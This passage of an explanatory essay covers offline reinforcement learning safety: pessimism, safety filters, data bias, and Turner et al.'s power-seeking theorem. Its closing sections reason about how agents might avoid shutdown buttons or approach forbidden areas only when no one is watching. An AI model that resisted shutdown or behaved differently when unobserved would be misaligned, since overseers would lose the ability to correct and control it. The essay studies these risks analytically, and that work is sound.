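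Other recent methods also need someone to specify what is unsafe. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) trains a safety filter, which corrects a controller's risky commands. The filter learns from states labelled safe or unsafe so that it can avoid known dangers as well as unfamiliar situations, whereas an earlier method of this type treated familiar states as safe and unfamiliar ones as unsafe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines the recordings with knowledge of which states are safe to guarantee a safe policy with high probability.

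*DexDICE* (2026) gives some support to the idea of staying within the data. This imitation method learns from ten high-performing recordings, ten safe ones and a larger mixed dataset. On a benchmark of 38 tasks, behaviour cloning and several other imitation methods frequently violated the safety limits. DexDICE requires the agent to stay within the range of safe behaviour, but not to match how often the safe demonstrator did each thing. This worked better than matching those frequencies, which also copied the safe demonstrator's mediocre performance. As in the Safety Gymnasium test, though, people first had to sort the recordings, here using thresholds for reward and cost.

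People also choose how strong the pessimism is. In Safety Gymnasium, the best setting of ATAC's β ranged from 0.1 to 100 across tasks, and no single value was best on more than six of the 16. Li and colleagues found these settings by running the trained agents in the simulator and measuring their costs. Doing the same with a real robot would mean running unsafe agents to find the safe one, a risk that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

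### How the safety can fail

Pessimism does not protect against dangerous behaviour in the data. Filtering the data helps only if the labels identify the danger, and they may miss a driver who ran red lights without having an accident.

Recorded collisions can also cause problems if an algorithm treats them the same as successful runs. According to *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), the algorithm may become too cautious or develop a bias towards unsafe behaviour.

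Broadening a dataset with only safe recordings can make an agent useless in new ways, like the robots that stood still, without giving it new ways to be dangerous. But larger and more varied datasets are harder to check, so they are more likely to contain something unsafe.

The corollary assumes that the agent acts in the environment that produced the data. On a slipperier floor, an action that was safe in every recording could take the robot to a state that no recording covers. The tests described earlier, in which researchers altered the actions of trained walking robots, show how badly offline agents can do when their actions stop having the expected effects.

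It also assumes familiar starting states. Pessimism gives an agent a reason to stay within its data but may not help it return. If the agent starts somewhere unfamiliar, every available action has a very low value because its outcome is unknown, so the values give little guidance on which to take. A neural network may still generalise well enough when the difference from its data is small. In the Meta-World tests, ATAC often succeeded with goals that were not in its data.

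### Steering an agent through its data

Li and colleagues hope that developers could use the survival instinct deliberately, by choosing data that steer an agent towards good behaviour even when the reward is imperfect. The agent might then learn to behave well without examples of bad behaviour. They suggest that developers could teach a system to avoid hateful speech without first collecting any, or to treat patients without first harming some. Their experiments cover only a grid world and simulated robots.

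They warn that a different reward may not correct for biases in the data, including gender, racial and other social biases. Suppose the doctors in a set of hospital records never offered one group of patients a particular treatment. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, continuing as the doctors did is worth at least −100, whatever the reward within that range. Li and colleagues would give the missing treatment their lowest value, −200, so the agent would never choose it. Larger penalties for the recorded decisions would not help, because the lowest value falls with the lowest reward.

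Adding records in which those patients did receive the treatment could help, because the agent could then use the reward to choose between treating and not treating. Robustness to the reward protects an agent trained on good data from a bad reward, as it protected the Hopper from negated rewards, but it also makes an agent trained on bad data hard to correct with a better reward. Li and colleagues therefore ask researchers to document how they collected and cleaned their data.

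### What this implies about shutdown

The survival instinct could affect how an agent responds when someone tries to stop it, even though it is not a wish to stay switched on. This possible effect is an inference from how pessimism works, and Li and colleagues did not test it.

If recording ends whenever an operator presses a stop button, the data don't show what happens after a stop, so a pessimistic agent avoids being stopped, provided the data show some way to carry on. For example, if operators stopped a robot whenever it approached a staircase, the agent might learn to keep away from stairs, as they intended. But if the data also contain uninterrupted runs near the stairs from times when nobody was watching, the agent could stay within the behaviour its data cover just as well by waiting until it was alone to approach them.

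As in the example of the loop and the exit, if the stop were recorded as an ending worth zero, whether the agent avoided or sought the button would depend on the sign of the reward. If the recording instead continued while the robot was paused, with the same reward as working, the agent would have no reason to do either.

A strongly pessimistic agent should therefore accept being stopped only if its data cover stopping as an ordinary outcome. Even then, it may not accept being stopped if the data also include ways to avoid the button that earn more reward. But if no recording shows anyone disabling the button, disabling it would also lead to an unknown future, and pessimism would discourage it.

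*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reaches a different conclusion about agents that are free to use their whole environment. It proves that certain symmetries in an environment make it optimal, for most reward functions, to keep a range of options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. In a simplified example, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a random value. Being switched off is the best outcome only about a quarter of the time, so the agent avoids it under most rewards.

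In Turner and colleagues' result, agents tend to avoid shutdown because more options remain open to them if they keep running. A pessimistic offline agent ignores most of those options because its data don't cover them. If every recorded run ends in an orderly pause and none shows a way of avoiding it, the agent should accept the pause under nearly any reward. But if the data cover many ways of continuing and only one way of being stopped, Turner and colleagues' reasoning may apply to the options in the data, and most rewards would again favour continuing.

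Both arguments concern policies that maximise the relevant values, which trained agents may not do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramar extended the shutdown result to agents with learned goals, under assumptions about how those goals fit the training data. It also cites Turner's own argument that trained policies do not optimise reward as a reason for caution in applying his theorems to them. The same caution applies to pessimistic agents, since ATAC incurred costs in Safety Gymnasium even though its training data contained none.
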